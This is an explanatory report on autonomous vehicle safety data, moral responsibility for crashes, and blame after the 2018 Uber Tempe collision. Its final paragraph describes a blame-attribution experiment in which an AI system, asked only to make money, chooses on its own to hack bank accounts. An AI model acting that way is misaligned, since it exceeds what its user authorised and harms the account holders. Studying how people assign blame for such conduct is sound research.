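Robotaxis often drive empty, so there may be nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, 31 had no occupants, and their crashes were less likely to injure anyone. If crashes of empty cars had led to injuries as often as crashes of occupied ones, Waymo's rate of crashes with known or possible injuries would have been about 66% lower than the human rate instead of 75% lower. Empty cars therefore explain only a small part of the difference. Waymo adds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in crashes with airbag deployment is about as large.

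Other differences are harder to remove. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and the researchers had no mileage data to adjust for speed limits or time of day. The human drivers also had older cars on average. To account for this, Swiss Re, a reinsurer that has worked with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles with those for recent human-driven models. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims, almost the same as the 92% difference when compared with all human-driven cars. The comparison also has a more basic limit. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the results are little evidence of how they would perform on a snowy country road.

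Streetsblog argues that "safer than humans" is too low a standard. It points out that crash counts don't include robotaxis passing school buses, stopping in bicycle lanes or blocking emergency vehicles. It also reports that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars, and that people in cars die at ten times the rate of people on public transport.

More traffic could cancel out some of the benefit. Waymo replies that its service would cause a net increase in crashes only if total driving rose by more than 80%, but this depends on how its passengers would otherwise have travelled. If Waymo's crash rate is 80% lower than that of human drivers, it can drive five miles for every human mile it replaces before crashes increase. If its passengers would otherwise have taken the train, it replaces no human driving, so all its crashes are additional.

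Waymo's safety record supports releasing its own system, but not those of other companies. American operators must report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo is the only major one to publish enough mileage data for this kind of study. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring operators to report mileage by month and place, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately.

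### Partial automation shows little benefit

Waymo's results are not evidence that Level 2 systems are safe, because the safety of those systems depends on both the car and the driver supervising it. In the United States, IIHS (2024) and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), found little evidence that Level 2 systems prevent crashes. Harkey compared them to conveniences such as "power windows or heated seats".

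HLDI examined insurance claims for the Nissan Rogue from 2017 to 2019. Cars with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, did not reduce claims further. The results for older BMWs were similar.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then studied police-reported crashes in 17 states, looking only at types that partial automation might prevent. Rogues with emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with no such features, while those with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer. But the apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch it on, as on motorways. The system can't prevent crashes while it is off, so something else about these cars or their owners must have contributed to the difference. Better headlights may be part of the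 explanation, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them and the difference in crashes was greatest after dark.

The study doesn't prove that partial automation is useless. Neither the insurers nor the police knew whether the system was on during a crash, so a modest benefit on motorways could have gone unnoticed. The cars were also five to eleven years old by 2024, and newer systems might do better.

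### How Tesla's sevenfold advantage shrinks

Tesla claims a large safety benefit for Full Self-Driving, its Level 2 system. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) cites recent company safety reports in which drivers using the system travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision, which Tesla defines as one that deploys an airbag.

| Comparison group | Miles per major collision | Advantage of Full Self-Driving |
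|---|---|---|
| Tesla's estimate of the US average | 699,000 | 7.3 to 8.2 times |
| Teslas driven manually with active safety features | 2.1 million | 2.4 to 2.7 times |

The larger advantage comes mostly from how the comparison was made. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* reports that Reuters found Tesla had counted only airbag crashes for its own cars but had used a US rate that included minor crashes. Electrek (2026) reports that this error inflated the claimed safety level by a factor of three. Dividing the claimed 7.3-fold advantage by three reduces it to about 2.4-fold.

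Koopman notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average American car is also more than 12 years old and may lack emergency braking. The benefit of a newer car therefore appears in the statistics as a benefit of Full Self-Driving. He adds that Tesla's other comparison group, cars without active safety features, consists of Teslas made before 2014.

The comparison with other Teslas is much fairer, and Tesla calls it the most direct and statistically valid, but the ratio depends on which edition of the figures one uses. TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter* compares the 5.1 million miles with 2.3 million for manual driving, which lowers the advantage to 2.2 times. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reports 715 major collisions behind the 5.1 million figure, so chance can't explain a gap of this size.

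Manual driving might appear more dangerous than Full Self-Driving because drivers choose when to switch the system on. Suppose that the system prevents no crashes and that people use it only in easy conditions. Of their manual miles, 80% are in easy conditions and 20% are in heavy rain, roadworks and other hard conditions, where a crash is eight times as likely. Manual driving would then appear 2.4 times as dangerous, the same as the lower end of Tesla's range.

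That example is hypothetical. Tesla's *Article 39*, its submission for European approval, reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, across all classes of road. Motorway driving is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference. But conditions vary within each class of road, and the people who use the system may be more careful or own newer Teslas. Drivers may also take over just before driving gets difficult, and the miles that follow count as manual. Outside researchers would need the underlying records, or preferably a randomised trial, to separate these effects.

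EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026) reports that Tesla gave these numbers to the Dutch and Swedish authorities as evidence, and that ten of the eleven researchers who reviewed Tesla's method found fault with it. The Dutch regulator approved the system, while Sweden's transport agency said it would examine the basis for the headline figures. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims and warned that the claims may affect how drivers use the system.

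Even if Tesla's system reduces crashes when a driver supervises it, that doesn't show that it would be safe without the driver. If the driver prevents 49 of every 50 crashes the system would otherwise cause, a car that crashes every 5 million miles with a driver would crash every 100,000 miles without one. Tesla doesn't publish how often drivers have to prevent a crash.

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin provide more direct but limited evidence. Fortune (2026) reports 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, about eight times the average human rate. Most of the cars had a safety monitor on board, so the record doesn't reflect the software alone. Companies also report minor crashes that people do not, so the comparison is unfair to Tesla, just as Tesla's own US average is unfair to human drivers. If 22% of the 14 crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as in the IIHS study, there would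 be about three, compared with 1.6 expected from human drivers. At the human rate, three or more would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The true share is probably higher than 22%, since NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents just before the Austin service opened.

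## Who is morally responsible for what the car does?

Even if a company meets every reasonable standard for release, its cars will still injure people. When that happens, it may be hard to find anyone who did something wrong. Some philosophers think learning machines make this inevitable.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people usually assign responsibility for machines. The operator learns from the manual what a machine will do, which gives her control over it. Someone who burns her house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

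Nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that learns. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. It learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who is responsible if an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity. Its programmers could not fully predict or control it, and its commanding officer's orders did not determine what it did. The weapon can't suffer, so punishing it would make no sense. Combined, the two arguments run as follows:

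1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the things a learning machine does, or can foresee them well enough.
3. The machine cannot be morally responsible either.
4. So when one of these things causes harm, nobody is morally responsible.

Suppose a Level 4 car hits the worker beside the maintenance lorry while the commuter is asleep in the car. The car's software includes a neural network, which engineers train on examples instead of writing every rule themselves. At dusk, the network misclassifies the striped panel on the back of the lorry as a roadside barrier, so the car does not slow down. No engineer wrote this error into the software, and the car had stopped for every parked lorry in tests.

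Premise 2 fits this car less well than it fits the lift. Matthias is mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while people use them, whereas a robotaxi company can train its software beforehand, test a fixed version and then release it. Engineers still can't list everything the network will do, because it stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read like a set of rules, but the company decides which version to release and when.

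### Does the user share responsibility?

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) accept that users should have a duty to watch the road and intervene for as long as this prevents crashes. For example, if automation reduced accidents by 15% and attentive users could reduce deaths by another 15%, users would have to pay attention.

The duty becomes indefensible when people cannot carry it out. In Germany, cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres from 2005 to 2009. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore imagine a user watching for an accident that might happen once every 2 million kilometres. If she travels 15,000 kilometres a year, she would wait more than 130 years for it. She might also cause a crash by intervening when there was no danger. If the state publicly blames her for a death she had no real chance of preventing, the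 accusation is false, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider it a form of defamation.

This doesn't excuse every supervising driver. Level 2 cars can need help much more often than once in 2 million kilometres, and most of the drivers on Volvo's test track avoided the obstacle. A driver who watches a film in such a car is still at fault. But when a predictable share of drivers fail even with their eyes on the road, a crash alone is weak evidence that a driver was careless.

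A user who can't intervene has still chosen to travel in a machine that may hurt someone. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin ask whether that makes her responsible for the crash itself. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that luck can affect how much blame people deserve, but only if they have already done something wrong. In his view, a driver who speeds and kills a child deserves much more blame than one who speeds and hits nobody. A faultless driver who kills a child running out from behind a parked car will feel terrible but has no reason to reproach himself.

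Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is faultless, because driving always puts other people at risk. Blame is a matter of degree, so it makes little sense for luck to count for nothing when a driver has no fault and for a great deal when she has slightly more. The commuter whose car hit the worker did the same thing as every other user but was unlucky. They conclude that she is responsible for taking the risk, but shares that responsibility with all the other users.

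This argument is more convincing for owners of automated cars than for robotaxi passengers. Bus passengers also create demand for a vehicle that might hit someone, but few people would hold them responsible if it did.

### The company and its many hands

Premise 1 is too strict if it requires someone to foresee the exact event. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, describes dangerous equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. A person who knowingly uses it can be responsible for the harm it causes, even though she could not have predicted what it would do. Similarly, the carmaker did not know that its network would misread this lorry, but it knew that its cars would encounter parked lorries at dusk. Whether it deserves blame depends on how carefully it prepared for them.

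Companies can also foresee misuse. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes a study by Nordhoff and colleagues based on 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Users said drivers could easily get around safeguards such as the check for hands on the wheel. Some drivers knowingly broke the rules, while others used the system in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or its limits were unclear. If a company knows this and could make misuse harder at little cost, it shares the blame for crashes that follow. The company's share need not reduce the blame on a driver who broke the rules.

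Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin give the best argument for limiting manufacturers' liability. If automated cars save lives, liability so heavy that companies stop developing them will lead to more deaths. They still want manufacturers to keep some responsibility as an incentive to improve their cars, and they would not protect a company that knowingly sold a car with a major defect because repairs were too expensive. Nyholm overstates their position by describing them as arguing that manufacturers should not be held responsible. Their argument is about how much liability companies should bear, so it can't show that a particular company did nothing wrong.

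Even if the company did something wrong, there may be no individual in it who did. Political theorists described this as the problem of many hands long before machine learning was common. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to a car whose manufacturer buys digital systems from another company, and those systems may include machine learning from a third. Some of the data comes from other drivers, and separate agencies set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Each person controls a small part of what happens and may have a good excuse when something goes wrong.

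Suppose that ten teams each build a part that works in 999 of every 1,000 work zones, and that the car needs all ten parts. If the parts fail independently, the car will fail in about one work zone in 100. Each team met its target, but somebody should have calculated the combined risk. If the managers gave nobody that job, they are at fault. An apparent responsibility gap may therefore be ordinary bad management. Responsibility is harder to assign when the managers did the calculation and reduced the risk as far as they reasonably could, but the car still hit the worker.

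### Could the car be responsible?

Most philosophers in this debate think that today's cars can't be morally responsible. Nyholm accepts that a car can act in a limited sense, because it pursues a destination, responds to its surroundings and follows traffic rules. But it can't understand criticism, defend what it did or change its behaviour in response to a good reason. He compares it to a small child supervised by a parent. Sparrow's point about punishment also counts against holding the car responsible, because engineers who retrain its software or take it off the road are repairing it, not punishing it.

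Some philosophers disagree. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* cites Christian List's suggestion that AI systems might be responsible in the way that organisations are. People already blame companies, which don't have minds like a person's. But a company has directors who can explain its decisions, apologise and change its policies, and a car does not. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, discusses punishing machines for military harms. Even if there were a good case for punishing a machine, we would still need to ask what the people who built and deployed it had done, because otherwise a company could escape blame by blaming the car.

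### Paying the worker and blaming someone

Society sometimes bears the cost of an accident that is nobody's fault. Matthias's example is a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose that users of automated cars share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on mileage. If 100,000 cars cause 20 serious crashes a year, costing an average of €500,000 each, each owner would pay €100 a year.

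Their proposal fits the idea that users share responsibility for the risk, but a flat charge gives manufacturers no reason to make their cars safer. Charging more for models that crash more often would partly solve this, provided buyers took the charge into account.

Compensating a victim doesn't settle who deserves blame. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that as robots are used more, people may want retribution when nobody deserves it. He thinks this gap is much harder to close than gaps in liability. Although an insurer can pay compensation on behalf of whoever is liable, nobody can deserve punishment for someone else. The danger is that people will look for a scapegoat.

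*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the argument's starting point, people's desire for retribution. It treats this desire as a deontological intuition, roughly a judgement that an act is right or wrong whatever its consequences, and argues that such intuitions can be debunked. If this is correct, governments have to manage public anger after a crash, but that anger doesn't give them a reason to punish anyone.

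The worker might want something other than punishment, such as an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, only one of which concerns blame. The last column applies them to the worker's case.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise here |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to each other | The engineers can't tell him why the network saw a barrier |
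| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | The agency approved the car using tests that the company keeps secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to fulfil them | Nobody thought it was their job to ask about road workers |

A company could close the last of these gaps by assigning someone the job, and an agency could close the public accountability gap by refusing to accept secret tests as grounds for approving a car. Both steps are possible even if no one deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticise attempts to solve the whole problem with better software or new liability rules, and instead propose designing for meaningful human control.

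### Which premise do the critics reject?

Nyholm objects to the assumption behind premise 2 that the machine acts on its own. He argues that people and automated cars work together, with people in charge. If an adult plans a bank robbery and supervises a child who carries the gun, the adult is responsible, even though the child does most of the work. Similarly, people decide where the car should go, which rules it should follow and whether to change its software.

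Nyholm uses two crashes from 2016 to show how the responsible party can vary. In February, one of Google's test cars hit a bus in California, and the company said "We clearly bear some responsibility". In May, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that its sensors had not detected, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their technology. He thinks Google's answer fits a car that its engineers monitor and update, while Tesla's answer fits a car that a person inside is actively supervising.

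Nyholm suggests deciding who is most responsible in a particular case by asking who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe its behaviour and who understands how it works. For the sleeping commuter's Level 4 car, the answer to most of these questions is the company. For a Level 2 car the answers conflict, because the driver can stop the car but the company knows much more about how it works. Nyholm's account of Tesla's position also assumes that the driver would step in if needed, but the experiments on attention show that a person assigned to supervise may not do so effectively.

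*The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, a reply to Nyholm, raises the further problem that several people may be involved in what a car does without obviously working together. The bank robber and the child share a plan, but the commuter has never met the engineers, and a supplier may not know which car will use its component. Nyholm acknowledges that these cases are very difficult and does not try to settle them.

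Johannes Himmelreich also rejects premise 2. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), he argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon causes harm without controlling the weapon directly, and that they can be responsible because they are in command. The managers who released the commuter's car seem to be in a similar position, because they could have kept it off the road. The crash was therefore within their control, but blaming them also requires showing that they should have decided differently.

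In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard objects mainly to premise 1. He argues that responsibility is more flexible than the premise implies, and that existing practices can cope with new kinds of machines. On this view, people can demand an explanation from the company, or insist that it change its software, without first proving that somebody had the control and foresight needed for blame. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, Tigard thinks that once the concepts are clear, there is no gap. His view is plausible for explanations and repairs but less convincing for punishment, since a more flexible concept of responsibility would not make it fair to punish an engineer who could not have prevented the crash.

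Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Simpson and Müller, who accept that sometimes nobody may be to blame but deny that this is a serious problem. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. Simpson and Müller would accept learning machines on similar terms if the machines reduce the overall risk, minimise the risk to each person and are as reliable as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as reasonable care. Engineers have a good idea of the answer for a bridge, but not yet for software whose behaviour is hard to predict and depends on several companies and its users.

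### Decisions engineers make beforehand

The responsibility-gap argument doesn't apply to behaviour that companies choose, such as how much room a car leaves when it passes a cyclist, because the people who make these decisions have control and time to consider what will happen. An error such as mistaking a lorry for a barrier is different, because nobody decided that the car should make it.

Programmers have time to think about an emergency in advance, which drivers lack, and this difference matters morally. *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* considers a driver who steers a full school bus into a pedestrian on the pavement to avoid an obstacle that would kill everyone on board. Under German criminal law the driver's act is not justified, although a court may excuse it. Real drivers usually react by reflex, and prosecutors are unlikely to charge them unless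 their negligence caused the dilemma. A programmer who writes a rule for the same situation can't claim to have acted by reflex.

In *Commentary: Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Keeling (2017) uses the term "moral design problem" for the question of how manufacturers should program cars to allocate harm in such collisions. The best-known attempt to find out what the public thinks is the Moral Machine, an online survey reported in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018). Respondents saw a car that could not avoid killing someone and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. The possible victims differed in things such as number, age, sex, social status and whether they were crossing legally. The survey collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

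Participants most strongly preferred saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. However, participants chose to take part, and many were young men, so the results don't represent the population of any country. The survey also told participants who would die, information a real car would not have.

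Germany's Ethics Commission had already rejected one of the most popular preferences in its 2017 report. It said that when an accident is unavoidable, a car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also rejected weighing victims against each other, but said that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. Germany banned weighing lives by personal features in its 2021 law on autonomous driving.

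Supporters of the ban argue that everyone has an equal right to life, so a majority can't vote to make older people more expendable. Opponents can reply that a child who dies loses more years of life than a man of eighty, and that many older people would themselves choose to save the child. But the ban also keeps companies from collecting data on people's age and health to rank them, and from relying on guesses that will often be wrong. It should still allow a car to slow down more for a child on the pavement because children are more likely to run into the road, since the car would be predicting how the child will move without giving the child's life a higher value.

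### Most dilemmas are about small risks

A more fundamental objection to the Moral Machine is that it describes the wrong decisions. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) say that such extreme cases rarely happen, and cite the criticism that these cases leave out the uncertainty of real driving. They study a car stuck behind a cyclist. If the car follows, it delays its passenger and may make the cyclist nervous. If it overtakes, it may have to enter the oncoming lane or pass too close to the cyclist.

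An invented example shows why these decisions matter even though each looks trivial. Suppose a company's cars overtake cyclists 100 million times a year. If they leave a 1-metre gap, they injure 40 cyclists and 5 people in cars. If they leave 1.5 metres, they move further into the oncoming lane and injure 15 cyclists and 10 people in cars. The wider gap almost halves total injuries but doubles those among people in cars. Whoever sets the gap decides how to distribute harm, without knowing the name or age of anyone who will be hurt.

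Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin make a related point using the example of a glued-in windscreen, which makes a car safer for its occupants but may delay rescuers after a crash just long enough for an occupant to die. Fitting it was still in that occupant's interest, because it reduced her risk when the carmaker made the decision. The wider gap cannot be defended this way if it increases the risk to people who only ever travel by car. They might have to accept it for a different reason, such as that they endanger cyclists more than cyclists endanger them.

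Suryana and colleagues show how such a judgement can become part of the software. Their simulated car calculates a score between 0 and 1 for how well its behaviour satisfies the cyclist, the driver and the policymaker who wants it to stay in its lane. It plans a new route when a score falls too low. The policymaker's score starts to fall when the car crosses the centre line:

score = e^(−0.2 × distance over the line)

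If the distance is in metres, the score is 0.82 at 1 metre and 0.67 at 2 metres. The researchers chose 0.2 and say that others can adjust it. A larger number would make the car less willing to cross the line, so it might stay behind the cyclist for longer.

### Who may decide how to share the risk?

Companies have the expertise to choose the numbers that determine how a car divides risk between its passengers and other people, but they also have an interest in protecting their paying passengers. Letting each passenger choose would respect her values, but she would also be choosing risks for strangers. A survey would include some of those strangers, but a popular preference can still be unfair to a minority. Elected legislatures have the best claim to decide, because the people affected can vote them out and courts can protect individual rights. Legal rules can also be fairly specific. For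 example, German traffic rules require drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking cyclists in towns, and 2 metres elsewhere.

But no legislature can set every number in the software. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), by an expert group appointed by the European Commission, addresses this problem and makes 20 recommendations. It says that automated cars should not put any category of road user at greater risk than conventional driving does, and that they should help correct existing inequalities, such as the greater danger to pedestrians and cyclists.

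The group considers a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash acceptable if it follows from general principles for distributing risk, but does not prescribe whom the car should hit. It wants the public to take part in discussing these principles. It also recommends clearly assigning duties to the people involved, ensuring that they can explain what a car did, and establishing fair ways to assign blame and compensate victims.

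These recommendations are not binding, but they suggest a reasonable division of work. Legislators could set limits on the risk to each group, companies could choose the numbers within those limits, and a regulator could check the results. The regulator would need injury and mileage data for each group of road users. If a company published only a total, the wider gap would look like an improvement, and people in cars would not know that their own risk had doubled.

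### When is there really nobody to blame?

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". For crashes, distinguishing between not knowing who is at fault and knowing that nobody is at fault is also useful. The worker's case can be either, depending on what happened before the crash.

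If engineers report that the network misreads striped panels and a manager releases it anyway, the manager is to blame, even though the network learned the mistake by itself. If a company has its cars leave only a narrow gap when overtaking because this saves time, and a cyclist is hurt, the people who chose that gap have to justify it. If ten teams meet their targets but nobody calculates the combined risk, the managers have failed, even if no engineer has.

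In other cases someone was careless, but outsiders can't find out who. The company may have deleted its test records, or its suppliers may all blame each other. Better records and a duty to disclose them would help here, but a new theory of responsibility would not.

A real gap in blame remains if the company tested its car thoroughly, reduced the risk as far as it reasonably could and had no warning of this kind of mistake. That can happen, as it can with a bridge, and blaming someone anyway would be unfair. The company would still owe the worker an explanation, as far as it can give one, and he should receive compensation. It would also have to correct the fault or keep its cars away from such lorries, because the crash has now given it warning.

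## Do people blame the driver fairly?

The people who get blamed for a crash are not necessarily the people who deserve it. The supervising driver is easy to blame because she was in the car, had a duty to watch the road and could have braked. The engineers worked in an office and may have made their decisions years before the crash.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish studied several well-known accidents, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of an Air France airliner, and how the media covered them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses that term for cases in which people wrongly hold a human responsible who had little control over an automated system. EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense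 of the nearest human operator, even if nobody intends it to.

A moral crumple zone seems most likely when control is spread across many people and machines, so that the causes of an accident are hard to see, while one person close to it has a formal duty to step in but much less power to do so than that duty suggests. The risk also seems higher if the people who first describe the accident, such as the company or the police, start with what that person did.

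A driver is a moral crumple zone only if the blame she receives is misplaced. The term fits if a Level 2 car swerves into a barrier within half a second and people blame her. If she was watching a film while the car drifted slowly off the road, she deserves at least some of the blame. To judge a real case, we need to know what the driver could have done and whether blaming her let someone else escape blame.

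### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 p.m., Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed her. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driving seat.

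The table combines the NTSB timings reported by Smart Cities Dive with details from *Blind Spot*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI.

| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected Herzberg, then kept changing its classification of her and restarted its tracking each time |
| 1.5 s | Planned to steer around her as if she were stationary |
| 1.2 s | Recognised that a collision was imminent |
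| 0.2 s | Alerted the operator that the car was slowing down |

Because Herzberg was not at a crossing, the software did not classify her as a pedestrian. Each new classification erased the record of her movement, so the software failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

The car was also unable to brake hard when the software recognised the danger. Uber's developers had disabled emergency manoeuvres under computer control because they made the car behave erratically. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking, which Streetsblog USA reports was incompatible with Uber's system. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was a little over 20 metres from Herzberg and needed about 27 metres to stop. By a rough calculation, immediate full braking would still have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 10 and 20 mph.

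The alert came far too late to help, because even the fastest group in Zhang and colleagues' collection of takeover experiments needed 0.69 seconds on average to take over. But the late alert excuses the test operator less than it would excuse a Level 3 driver, because her job was to watch the road the whole time.

### The case against the operator

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television talent show, *The Voice*, at the time of the crash. The police found from the video inside the car that she had looked down towards her right knee 166 times in just under 22 minutes, for a total of 6 minutes and 47 seconds, or almost a third of the time. Her last look down lasted 5.3 seconds, and she looked up half a second before the impact. She told the NTSB that she had been monitoring messages on the car's central screen and had not used her phone until she called the emergency services.

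The police concluded that the crash was "entirely avoidable". They calculated that the driver could have braked at least 0.57 seconds sooner, which would have given Herzberg time to get out of the way.

The case against Vasquez is stronger than the case against the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track. Those drivers were watching the obstacle, whereas Vasquez was looking at her lap. She was also paid to supervise an unfinished system, and Uber trained its operators to keep their hands near the wheel. Vigilance decrement may explain why an operator's mind wanders, but she can still choose not to start a television show on her phone.

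Her defenders can accept all this and still argue that Uber gave her a job that people predictably do badly. Long stretches of uneventful driving would tempt many operators to look for something else to do. This explains her behaviour and perhaps reduces her blame, but some blame is still fair because she had enough control over where she was looking.

### What Uber did, and whom prosecutors charged

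Less than five months before the crash, Uber cut the operators in each test car from two to one, Fortune (2019) reports. Cruise was using two. Some Uber employees warned managers that it would be harder to stay alert alone. A second operator can also notice that a colleague is watching her phone, though a company spokesman said the second person had been there only to record data.

The NTSB found that the Uber unit running the tests had no formal safety plan, no dedicated safety staff and no proper operating procedures. Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how hard the operators' task would be. It later changed the software, and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

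NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the final report of November 2019, identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It also listed failings at Uber as contributing factors, including inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency.

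The county attorney's office responsible for Tempe passed the criminal case to another county because it had once worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. In March 2019, the second county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and charged nobody else. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

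Vasquez's case therefore only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because prosecutors had good evidence that she neglected a duty she could have performed. But public blame and criminal punishment fell on her, the person nearest the crash, although managers had removed several protections that would have made her lapse less dangerous. A finding that Uber committed no crime doesn't mean its managers did nothing wrong.

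Uber's managers could also foresee a lapse in a way that Vasquez could not. A company with hundreds of operators watching prototypes for thousands of hours can be nearly certain that one of them will look away at a bad moment, though it cannot know which one. It can plan for that with a second operator, a camera that checks attention or a car that brakes by itself. People can blame the company for neglecting these precautions without blaming the operator any less.

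Herzberg got some of the blame too. Within a day or so of the crash, Tempe's police chief said it would have been hard to avoid in any kind of car and criticised crossing the road at night outside a crosswalk. The police department later contradicted the claim that the crash would have been hard to avoid.

### When driver and car both make mistakes

Researchers test whether people judge drivers unfairly by asking participants to assign blame for invented crashes, since a single prosecution can't show how people judge in general. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad and colleagues, 2020) describes cars that kill a pedestrian while two drivers, such as a person and an automated system, share control. Participants blamed the driver who erred more when only one did, whether human or machine, but they blamed the machine less when both erred. Nguyen,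 Xu and colleagues (2026) summarise the finding the same way. The result for crashes where both erred is the most relevant to Tempe, where the software and the operator both failed.

Beckers and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing the moral crumple zone. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that automation had made her less able to prevent the crash, so their blame did not come simply from overestimating what she could do.

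It is less clear that these participants were unfair. A Level 2 driver has accepted responsibility for the driving, so someone who calls her "responsible" may only be describing her role. Participants may also think she should answer for switching the system on. To rule out these readings, researchers would have to ask participants separately whether she had a duty, whether she could have fulfilled it and whether she deserves blame.

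Franklin and colleagues (2021) found the opposite pattern. Their participants blamed automated drivers more than human drivers across the situations tested.

Both results can be right because they compare different things. Suppose a man gives a driver 60 points of blame and the car's software 40 for a crash to which both contributed. He then gives the software of a car with no human driver 80 points for a mistake, though he would have given a lone human driver 70 for the same mistake. He blames software less than a human when both contribute to a crash, but more than a human who makes the same mistake driving alone.

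The human supervisor may account for much of the difference. In a shared-control crash, the supervisor had a chance to correct the software's mistake, so failing to do so can seem decisive. When a car drives alone, there is no supervisor to blame. People also tend to expect machines to be nearly perfect, which could make an automated driver's mistake seem worse than the same mistake by a person. Researchers could test these explanations by describing the same crash to every participant, using the same blame scale, and changing only who was driving and whether anyone was supervising.

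Experiments outside driving show how much such details can matter. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts for money. In one version, the user told it to hack the accounts. In another, the user asked it only to make money, and it chose to hack the accounts. In the third, the system also chose the goal. Just over 50 people read each version and rated the blame from 0 to 100.

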